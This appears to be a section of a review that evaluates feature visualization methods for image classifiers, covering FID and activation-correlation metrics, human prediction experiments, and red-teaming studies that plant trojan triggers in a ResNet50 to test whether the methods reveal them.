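The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the program compares the two sets' averages and the way their numbers vary. With only one number per image, the formula would be

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two sets and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 0 and 3 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10. A lower FID means that the sets are more alike.

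FID scores a set of images as a whole, so Fel and colleagues added a score for single images, which they call plausibility. It measures the distance, in the network's intermediate layers, between a visualization and the nearest real images of its class. An exact copy of a training photograph would get a perfect score, even if it didn't help anyone understand the class.

One study compared MACO, the Fourier method and an older method that optimizes pixels, using 500 visualizations of ImageNet classes for each of three networks. MACO had the best FID and plausibility scores on all three. On FlexiViT, a vision transformer, its FID was 231, compared with 250 for the Fourier method and 247 for the pixel method.

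Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of this benchmark because a prior that forces images to look natural inevitably improves these scores. The same objection applies to MACO, though less strongly, because it copies the strength of every wave from photographs, so its images share this property with natural ones before the search begins.

The FlexiViT ablation, which removes MACO's components one after another, is more informative than the benchmark. It also reports the logit, the raw class score that the search maximizes. The transparency mask in the table fades out areas of the image that had little effect during the search.

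| Version | Distance to nearest real images | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| MACO without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO without the mask or crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO without the mask, crops or noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

(MACO's FID here differs from the benchmark's 231, so these figures are comparable only with each other.)

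Removing the crops and noise raised the logit from about 5 to 11.7 but worsened FID from about 208 to 324.5. For the same network and class scores, whether the version with or without them ranks higher therefore depends on whether a high logit or naturalness matters more. Fel and colleagues describe this as an inherent trade-off and note that plausible images do not necessarily maximize the logit.

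Fixing the wave strengths seems to help MACO mainly in combination with the crops, noise and other transformations, at least on this network. Without the transformations, the fixed wave strengths are the main remaining difference between MACO and the Fourier method, and the two methods score about the same, with the Fourier method slightly better on FID. With the transformations, MACO is better in every column of the table.

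### VITAL's comparison and its circularity

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with three other methods on several networks, making three images for each ImageNet class. One of the three, DeepInversion, maximizes the class score while also matching statistics of the network's internal activations on its training data. The last column gives the share of images for which CLIP's first choice among the 1,000 class names was correct. These are the results for ResNet50:

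| Images | Correct label from ResNet50 | FID | Correct label from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

FID is not an independent test of VITAL, because VITAL directly optimizes its images to match the activations of real photographs inside ResNet50, and this FID measures the same kind of match. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the score is "aligned with our objective". DeepInversion has a similar advantage. Its perfect labels are also unsurprising, because it directly optimizes the class score.

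DeepInversion has the best FID in the table, yet CLIP recognizes fewer than a third of its images. If an image contains patterns that ResNet50 mistakes for natural detail, a FID calculated with ResNet50 will also count them as natural. The ranking can also change with the network used to calculate FID. For images generated for another classifier, DenseNet121, DeepInversion has a better FID than VITAL with DenseNet121's own features (0.20 against 0.27), but a worse one with ResNet50's features (93.3 against 79.4).

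FID can also improve as recognition gets worse. When Görgün and colleagues gave VITAL only 5 reference photographs per class instead of 50, its FID on ResNet50 improved from 58.8 to 40.3, but CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 57.6%.

The scores also don't always agree with what people see. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's images easier to read at a resolution of 1,024 × 1,024 than at 224 × 224. But ResNet50 labelled only 2.1% of the images correctly at the higher resolution, compared with 29.4% at the lower one, and FID rose from 361 to 495. They used the lower resolution in their main table, which is fairer for comparing scores, but the higher resolution might be better for an actual explanation.

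### Recognition by other networks

CLIP had no part in making VITAL's images, so its column is the least circular in the table. Görgün and colleagues wrote 80 phrases for each class, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and averaged CLIP's representations of them. They then labelled each image with the class whose average was most similar to it. CLIP recognized VITAL's images almost as often as real photographs for ResNet50, and slightly more often for ViT-L-16, a vision transformer (68.2% against 64.8%). The real photographs were ones the network under study had labelled correctly.

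Fel and colleagues had done a similar test with six other image classifiers. The classifiers gave the intended label to 48–97% of MACO's images and 20–64% of the Fourier method's, depending on the classifier and the network under study. MACO did better in all 18 comparisons.

The two papers' results for MACO are hard to reconcile. In Fel and colleagues' test, other classifiers recognized at least 82% of the MACO images made for ResNetV2. In Görgün and colleagues' test, ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the MACO images made for ResNet50 itself. The tests used different networks and resolutions (512 × 512 and 224 × 224), but the size of the gap suggests that a method's score depends heavily on who runs the test.

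Even a fair test of recognition by other networks favors features that the networks share. Suppose five classifiers have all learned to recognize dogs by their faces, and one has also learned to answer "dog" whenever it detects a certain sticker. All five would label a picture of a dog's face "dog", but only that one would give the sticker the same label, so the sticker picture would score zero for recognition by the other four. It would still be the more useful picture to someone auditing that classifier.

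People may also be unable to read a picture that networks recognize well, because networks can share features that people cannot see, as in the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

Sometimes, though, transfer to another system is the whole aim. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, wanted images that activate chosen regions of the human brain. They could not calculate a gradient through a brain, so they used Inception V3, an image classifier, as a stand-in:

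1. They took recordings of people's brain activity, made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) while the people watched two hours of film clips.
2. They ran the same clips through Inception V3 and recorded about 78,000 values per frame, drawn from layers throughout the network.
3. They fitted a weighted sum of these values to predict the activity at each point in the visual cortex.
4. They searched for images that maximized the predicted activity of a region, relative to the other regions. The search used a Fourier basis, random crops and small rotations.
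5. They showed the images to people in a scanner.

The five target regions were an early visual area and regions associated with objects, faces, bodies and scenes. The paper reports individual results for two people. In each person, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and only in the face region for the other. Shinkle and Lescroart then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed these images to four other people. The early visual, face and body regions again responded significantly more to the images made for them.

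Here, a pattern that works only on Inception V3 is useless, because it would raise the predicted activity without affecting the brain. Measuring the brain's response therefore directly tests how strongly the images activate the system the researchers care about. The test compared synthetic images only with each other, so it doesn't show whether they activate a region more than a well-chosen photograph would. It also included no unregularized images, so it can't show how much the regularizers helped.

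### Image quality at a matched activation

Comparisons between methods are easier to interpret if the images activate the unit about equally. For each of 100 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features of DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues tuned each method until its images activated the feature about as strongly as the feature's top four dataset examples did. They then scored the images with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two models that rate image quality without a reference image and give better images higher scores.

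| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 |

EnergyDPS has the best result on both scores, but its lead over DiffExplainer on NRQM is negligible. The other methods rank differently on the two scores. NRQM also varies a lot between features. For one feature that seems to respond to wings, MACO scored 8.16 and DiffExplainer 3.89, although DiffExplainer scored higher over the 100 features.

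Matching the activations keeps a method from gaining an advantage simply by trading activation strength for naturalness, or the reverse. But the quality models rate only the image, not its relevance to the feature, so a sharp but irrelevant picture would score just as well. EnergyDPS also generates its images with a diffusion model trained to produce realistic photographs, so a high quality rating partly confirms that the diffusion model works.

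Matching may also put MACO at a disadvantage, because its search normally continues well past the activation of natural images. Borowski and colleagues found that stopping a search early gave dull, meaningless pictures. Zhou and colleagues could address this by also reporting MACO's quality at its usual settings, alongside the higher activation it reaches there.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

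None of these scores shows whether the network processes a visualization the same way as a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues designed a check for this that compares the activations the two produce at each layer.

To compare two images at one layer, they list all the layer's activations for each image and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. This measures whether the activations come in the same order of size, ignoring how large they are. Take a layer with four units:

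| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Correlation with the first photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Another cat photograph | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Visualization | 1 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Using ranks makes the check fairer to optimized images. If a visualization activated every unit ten times as strongly as a photograph does, the units' ranks would be the same, so the correlation would still be 1.

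A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even unrelated photographs have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use two baselines at each layer. The upper one, s, is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, such as two cats. The lower one, d, is the average correlation between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane. If v is the average correlation between photographs and visualizations of the same class, the normalized score is

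(v − d) / (s − d)

With s = 0.30, d = 0.10 and v = 0.12, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 means the visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means the visualizations resemble photographs of that class no more than photographs of other classes do.

They applied the check to Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), with visualizations made by the standard recipe from *Feature Visualization*. They chose output units because each has a known class. Comparing all the images at all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they randomly picked ten classes, made ten visualizations of each and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs the network had misclassified.

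Through the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0. In those layers, a visualization of a cat was about as different from photographs of cats as photographs of flowers or pizzas were. The score rose in the last third. Some rise is expected there because the search maximizes an output that depends directly on the last layers. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

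Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but the low scores extend into middle layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects. A picture that explains how the network recognizes cats should match photographs in those layers.

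Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image might get a low score by recalculating the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of ImageNet's classes, and NINCO has only objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within either collection were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. They infer that an ordinary shift away from the training data can't explain the low scores, unless the visualizations are even further from that data than NINCO is.

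This control is weaker than it looks, because both photographs in each new pair come from the same unfamiliar collection, whereas each visualization is unfamiliar to the network but is compared with a familiar photograph. Comparing ImageNet-V2 photographs with ImageNet photographs of the same class would be a closer match. If the visualizations are further away than NINCO, that explains their low scores but does not make them better explanations of how the network handles photographs.

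An image's layout may also lower the score. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position in the image. Photographs tend to show one object near the middle, while a visualization may repeat an eye or an ear across the image. The visualization could then activate the same channels as the photographs but at different positions, and so get a low correlation. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the difference is due to layout.

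### Later use of the check, and what passing means

Geirhos and colleagues recommend running this check on any new visualization method, and they note that results may differ for other networks. *Feature Accentuation* applied a version of it to its own method, which strengthens a feature within an existing photograph. The paper used Pearson correlation, which takes the sizes of activations into account, and averaged the result over the layers. Conventional visualizations again did badly, but accentuated images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other. The researchers call these accentuated images "supernatural images".

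Part of this success is by design, because the method's penalty keeps the activations in one layer close to those of the original photograph. Without the penalty, the internal activations became more like those of conventional visualizations. A strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, and a moderate penalty gave the best overall score.

Simple statistics might explain a score above that of real photographs, which the penalty alone does not. Suppose each cat photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern that all cats share and details specific to that photograph. If the details are independent and two photographs have a correlation of 0.3, the shared pattern alone would have a correlation of √0.3, or about 0.55, with each of them. An image with fewer such details can therefore score above the upper baseline without the network processing it more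 naturally than a photograph. So the upper baseline is not a true maximum, although Geirhos and colleagues describe it as one.

VITAL would probably do well on the check for a similar reason, since it matches activations at several layers. Görgün and colleagues did not run the check, but they plotted the last hidden layer's values for five dog breeds. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right clusters of photographs, while the Fourier method's collapsed to a single point far from any of them. The middle layers would be a harder test, because conventional visualizations already resemble photographs more in the last layers.

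Passing the check would show that the network processes a picture much as it processes photographs of the class, but not which parts of the picture matter. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. Suppose a unit responds only to the grass, and its visualization shows a realistic cow in a field. The picture would pass, as would a real photograph of a cow in a field, because the network processes them similarly. But a viewer would conclude that the unit detects cows. To find the mistake, someone would have to remove the cow and measure the unit's activation again.

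## Experiments with human participants

Feature visualizations are meant for people, but the scores in the previous section don't involve human viewers. Researchers have run two kinds of experiments with people. In a prediction task, participants look at images that explain a unit and then predict how the unit will respond to other images. In a rating task, they judge how clear an image looks or how well it fits a word or a photograph.

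Only a prediction task tests faithfulness, because the correct answers come from the network. If a researcher secretly swapped the labels on two explanations, the picture of the spaniel with the red collar could be paired with a unit that detects bicycles. People would rate the picture as highly as before, but their predictions about the unit would be wrong.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

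Borowski and colleagues tested how well people could predict which images activate hidden units in GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that produced very low activations. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant chose the one with the higher activation. The reference images were either visualizations made with the standard recipe from *Feature Visualization* or ImageNet photographs. A third condition had no reference images.

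The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with image networks, and covered 45 units. With visualizations, participants chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (the margins are two standard errors). With photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, they reached 92 ± 2%. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs when they answered correctly, and more often very confident. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

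Guessing narrows the gap between these percentages. If a person knows the answer on a share k of the trials and guesses on the rest, their accuracy is (1 + k)/2. An accuracy of 82% then corresponds to knowing 64% of the answers, and 92% to knowing 84%.

A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied how many reference images people saw. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) also repeated the original task online with 260 people, on a subset of the units.

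| Experiment | Photographs | Visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 9 high and 9 low references | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Second experiment, 9 high and 9 low references | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second experiment, 1 high reference | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| Online repeat of the first experiment | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% |

Photographs outperformed visualizations in every experiment, even when participants saw only one photograph. The often-quoted 82% is the best result for visualizations, which did much worse in both repeat experiments. Both the units and the participants changed between experiments, so it is hard to know which change caused the drop.

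Expertise made no significant difference in the second experiment, where 10 participants were experts and 13 were not. Participants were only slightly more accurate on units the researchers had picked for their readable visualizations, and they still did better with photographs than with visualizations. This is some evidence that published examples are not wildly unrepresentative.

Results differed greatly between units, which the average doesn't show. For one unit, four of the ten participants answered correctly with visualizations, but nine did with photographs. For another, these numbers were reversed.

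Borowski and colleagues also asked participants to rate how intuitive they found the visualizations of three readable units, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral. People can evidently get useful information from pictures they don't find especially intuitive, which is another reason not to use ratings in place of predictions.

The researchers made the task as easy as possible to estimate the most that visualizations could help. They took the low-activation test image from the bottom 20 of 50,000 photographs and the high-activation one from roughly the top 100. For the dog unit, this would mean choosing between a dog and a bicycle. Some participants also worked by elimination. If one test photograph clearly resembled the low-activation references, they chose the other, which they could do without knowing what activates the unit.

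### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualization often argue that it isolates what causes a unit to respond, whereas a photograph also contains whatever happened to be nearby. If so, people who have seen a visualization should be good at predicting how the unit's activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should expect its activation to fall when a square covers them.

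Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on 18 units of GoogLeNet. They took a photograph that strongly activates the unit and made two copies, each with a square covering 40% of the width and height. In one copy, the square was in the position that lowers the activation most. In the other, it was in the position that leaves the activation highest. Participants chose the copy with the higher activation. There were five conditions, with 50 online participants in each:

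| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine visualizations | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Five photographs and four visualizations | 66–67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

The paper's abstract gives 68 ± 4% for visualizations. Every kind of reference image helped significantly compared with having none, but no kind was significantly better than another. Mixing photographs with visualizations, as *Feature Visualization* had recommended, did not measurably improve results.

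People scored above chance without references because a unit that responds strongly to a photograph often responds to its main object. Always choosing the copy with more of the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform region did equally well. People with visualizations did only about four points better than these two rules, which use no information about the unit.

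Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. The task itself may be the problem. A square that large isolates a feature poorly, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. With scores between 60% and 67% and margins of 3 to 5 points, the experiment could easily miss a real difference between visualizations and photographs. The results are stronger evidence that visualizations have no large causal advantage than that the two are equally good.

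### Whether photographs have an unfair advantage

Photographs may do well in the first task simply because the test images are photographs too. If the references show dogs on lawns, a participant can choose the test photograph with a lawn and often be right without learning anything about dogs.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave two replies. First, the main purpose of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural inputs. Second, supporters of visualizations consider the images' independence from natural images an advantage, because it supposedly lets them capture more precisely what a unit responds to. That precision should have helped people predict responses to photographs, but it did not help them.

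The first reply is convincing for an auditor who wants to predict behaviour on photographs like those in the experiment. Matching lawns is useful if it gives the right answer on those photographs. But it would stop being useful for photographs from another source, where dogs might appear mostly indoors.

The covering experiment somewhat supports the objection. Both test images were copies of the same photograph, so people could not choose between them by their general resemblance to the references, and the photographs' advantage disappeared. But the task was so hard that almost any advantage might have disappeared.

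An experiment that varied the reference images and the test images separately would settle whether the advantage of photographs comes from their resemblance to the test images. Half of the participants would see photographs as references and half would see visualizations. Both groups would then make predictions about ordinary photographs and about images that resemble neither kind of reference, such as drawings or computer-rendered scenes. Visualizations should not be used as test images, because they would favor the group that had seen visualizations. Some of the photograph pairs should also make resemblance to the references misleading. For the dog unit, one test photograph could show a fur rug in a bare room and the other an empty kennel on a lawn. The objection would fail if the photograph group still predicted better on the drawings and the misleading pairs, and it would hold if that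 advantage disappeared.

### Larger and newer networks

Networks newer than GoogLeNet (2014) might be easier to explain, because a larger network has room to give each feature its own unit, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this by running the original prediction task on nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units, with 30 people judging each unit.

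Larger networks were no easier for people to predict, and training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no practical difference. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for all nine networks. No network was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were somewhat harder. With visualizations, people's accuracy tended to fall as the networks got better at classifying images.

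That decline may partly reflect the standard visualization method, which researchers had tuned mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for each network so that the results would activate their units to a comparable degree, but they could not revisit all the other choices. They also decided against a published method for visualizing vision transformers because one of its steps seemed hard to justify.

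Photographs were more helpful than visualizations in every network tested with both, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50. That network's visualizations were significantly more useful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, so people do learn more about a unit from the cleaner pictures that adversarial training produces, though still far less than they learn from photographs.

The 80% figure also depends on easy questions. In the same study, accuracy fell sharply when the test photographs had less extreme activations. An auditor would mostly see such photographs, since few inputs produce a unit's highest or lowest activations.

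### Predictions about named classes

Two later methods have also been evaluated with prediction tests, and both did better than the Fourier method. But in both cases many of the questions were about output units, and knowing the class name is almost enough to answer those.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the covering task. They analysed answers from 174 people, who each saw visualizations from the Fourier method, from MACO with its transparency mask, from MACO without the mask, or none. Each person answered 57 questions about 19 classes in three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer).

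The results are differences in log-odds, which are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a right answer and the chance of a wrong one. To give a sense of scale, the last column shows the accuracy people would reach with each method if they scored 60% without visualizations.

| Visualizations | Log-odds compared with none | Accuracy if none gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask | +0.92 | 79% |
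| MACO with mask | +0.69 | 75% |
| Fourier method | +0.26 | 66% |

The Fourier method's figure is inferred from its reported differences from MACO. MACO was significantly better than the Fourier method and than no visualizations. The mask made no significant difference. The vision transformer was the hardest network to predict.

Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks while the Fourier method does not. Their conclusion about the Fourier method is too strong. Its gain was not statistically significant, but it was close in size to the gain Zimmermann and colleagues detected in their covering experiment, a rise from 60% to 67%, or 0.30 in log-odds. The MACO study had fewer than 50 people in each group, which was probably too few to detect a gain of that size.

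MACO's own gain looks real, but it may show only that its images are recognizable. The classes included peacock, broccoli and hot dog. Someone who recognizes a peacock in the visualization can choose the copy where more of the peacock is visible, but they could do the same if given only the word "peacock". Testing a group that saw only the class names would show whether the images add anything, but the study had no such group. It also had no group that saw photographs.

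Participants can often solve this task with common sense alone. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the original covering experiment, and participants who saw no visualizations scored 83%. One of the two squares often landed on the background, which made the choice trivial, so for the main study the researchers moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

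This matters for the covering test that Görgün and colleagues ran on VITAL with 42 people in 2025. It covered four output units and nine hidden units of ResNet50:

| Method | Output units | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

They report no group without visualizations, so nobody can tell how much of these scores comes from common sense. If such a group would have scored close to the 83% in the MACO pilot, the Fourier method added very little. The differences between methods are also small. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the output units and 126 for the hidden units, which would put VITAL ahead of MACO by three and eight answers, respectively. The hidden units are the more interesting test because they have no class name to recognize, but nine units are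 too few to rank the methods in general.

### Ratings of clarity and fit

VITAL's main study, with 58 people, had three parts. In the first, participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected it. In the second, they saw patches of photographs that strongly activate a hidden unit and rated how well each visualization matched them. In the third, they saw only a visualization and described it in a word or short phrase. A text model then measured how close the description was to the class name.

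VITAL did best in all three parts. It received far more ratings of 4 or 5 than the other methods. In the third part, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than theirs, and its least recognizable images scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the class name in the first part reveals the answer. A person who has just read "hamburger" will look for a bun and may find one in a picture that would otherwise mean nothing. The photographs in the second part cause the same problem, and they also favour VITAL, because it optimizes its images to match the activations of such patches.

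Hiding the answer makes the third part a much better test of whether people can recognise what the images show. It still doesn't test faithfulness, because people's descriptions are compared with the class name, not with the network's behaviour. DiffExplainer's images suggested that CaffeNet's "bee" score might respond to flowers. If it does, an image of flowers would be an accurate explanation but would score badly, because people would describe it as "flowers". A picture of a bee would score almost perfectly whether or not the bee affected the network's output.

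Zhou and colleagues also used ratings to test EnergyDPS in 2026. Their raters were four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. For each of 100 sparse autoencoder features, the raters saw four images from one method at a time, without being told which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and scored how clearly it showed, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (a very clear one).

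| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but they disagree about how far ahead of MACO it is. Person 3 gave MACO almost the lowest possible score and put EnergyDPS 2.55 points ahead. The other three people put it ahead by only 0.13 to 0.42 points. EnergyDPS's lead over DiffExplainer is more consistent.

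The raters' descriptions also varied slightly less for EnergyDPS, as measured using CLIP's representations of the text (0.25, against 0.26 for DiffExplainer and 0.29 for MACO). Raters can agree on a wrong description, however. If the diffusion model put a red collar on every dog, all six raters might say that the feature responds to dogs with red collars, even if the collars had no effect on the feature.

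In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images of 100 sparse autoencoder features and 100 ordinary neurons. The features averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24. The same diffusion model produced both sets, so its ability to draw clear pictures cannot explain the difference. The result supports the view that these features are more uniform than neurons, though GPT-5.4 was the only rater.

The scoring can also penalize an accurate explanation. People would learn more about the dog unit from a set with three dogs and a fur rug than from one with four dogs, but the shared concept would be less obvious, so the set would probably get a lower score. With a small addition, the study could have included a prediction task. After describing each set, the raters could have chosen which of two new photographs activates the feature more, with some pairs taken from the middle of the feature's activation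 range. The same test could have covered dataset examples, which the study did not rate.

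## Tests on networks with known flaws

In 2015, Google Research's *Inceptionism* presented images optimized for one network's "dumbbell" class. The images contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. Google Research guessed that the training photographs might not include a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The arms were a surprise, and auditors hope to find such surprises when they use a method like this.

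An arm is evidence of a false association only if it would probably not have appeared without that association. Suppose a search with a simple smoothness penalty draws an arm 90% of the time if the network associates arms with dumbbells, and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing an arm then multiplies the odds of the association by 9. A stronger prior, such as a generator trained on photographs of weightlifters, would draw a better-looking arm, but it might draw one 95% of the time with the association and 90% without it, so seeing the arm would multiply the odds by only 1.06.

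Dataset examples would not have separated the arm from the dumbbell either, if every photograph contained both. An auditor would also need photographs of each one alone. If a held dumbbell scored 12, a dumbbell on a rack 9 and a bare arm 5, the arm would add to the score, but the network would still respond to a dumbbell on its own. The optimized images can't show this because they don't reveal what happens when the arm is missing.

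One striking picture also doesn't show how often a method succeeds. To measure that, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a network and count how many people find it.

### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a particular trigger. They used three kinds, with four triggers of each:

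| Kind | Trigger | Example | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in a certain texture | Jaguar fur gives "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

They planted the patches and styles by altering and relabelling one in every 3,000 training images. For the natural features, they relabelled about one in 1,500 images, using photographs that already contained the object and leaving them unaltered. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

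Each method then produced 100 images for each trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. For each method, 100 people looked at these images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Method | Prior | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier visualization | Fourier basis | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
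| CPPN visualization | A small network that draws smooth shapes | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| TABOR | Penalties on the trigger's size | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Adversarial patch | Total variation and random transformations | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | Image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | Image generator, retrained for each trojan | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | Real image patches | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
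| All methods together | – | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The two visualization rows are for the output unit of the trojan's target class. Visualizing the ten hidden neurons that most raised that output instead did no better with the Fourier method (12%) and did worse with the CPPN (24%).

Methods that relied on photographs did much better than the others on natural features. For patches, the CPPN did best, with 97% on the smiley emoji and 73% on a green star. The two generator methods scored 62–71% on the emoji and 16–37% on the star. These results fit the idea that a learned prior helps more when the flaw involves an ordinary object than when it involves a drawn symbol. But there were only four triggers of each kind, and the CPPN scored 1% on a strawberry patch. The methods also differ in more than their priors. The last four in the table optimize or select something that changes the network's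 output when added to other photographs, while the visualizations are whole images made from scratch.

Performance on a single trigger was hard to predict. RFLA-Gen scored 86–100% on three of the natural features but 1% on the fork, where the adversarial patch scored 90%. Casper and colleagues therefore sensibly recommend combining methods, though people who saw the images from all the methods scored 49%, against 47% for the best single method, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also gave the questions to CLIP, which did worse than people, so an automatic judge can't yet replace people in this test.

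The test provided a lot of information that an auditor would not have. The methods were given the class each trojan targeted and, where a trigger worked only on one kind of photograph, that kind as well. People knew that a trigger existed and saw it among the options. Casper and colleagues add that trojans tend to create unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary bugs. Also, no one had trained the network to mislead these methods.

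The study did not test plain dataset examples, because they can't reveal a trigger that the dataset lacks. This reason applies to the emoji but not to the fork, since the fork photographs came from ImageNet. An auditor could rank ImageNet photographs by their "cicada" score and set aside the real cicadas. Forks would probably stand out among the rest, since a fork triggers the wrong answer about 31% of the time. The study did test 16 attribution methods on photographs that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently did so.

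Of these methods, SNAFUE comes closest to using dataset examples. It optimizes artificial patches, finds the most similar images among about 265,000 real ones, pastes these into other photographs and keeps the pasted images that change the network's output most. On a ResNet-18 with no planted flaws, it found that pasting a young child into photographs of tandem bicycles could make the network classify them as tricycles. The researchers attribute this to bias in the training data. This is stronger evidence than the dumbbell images because the test adds a child without adding a tricycle. Pasting bare arms into unrelated photographs would test the dumbbell classifier in the same way.

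### Four secret triggers

The same network contained four more natural-feature trojans, whose triggers the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports each entry's guesses. Guessing the triggers is harder than identifying them in a multiple-choice test, although entrants still knew the target classes.

| Method | Spoon gives "lawn mower" | Carrot gives "drum" | Chair gives "coho salmon" | Potted plant gives "punching bag" |
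|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Some of the wrong guesses seem like reasonable descriptions of a network without planted flaws. For example, boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum. SNAFUE may have found real associations other than the planted ones.

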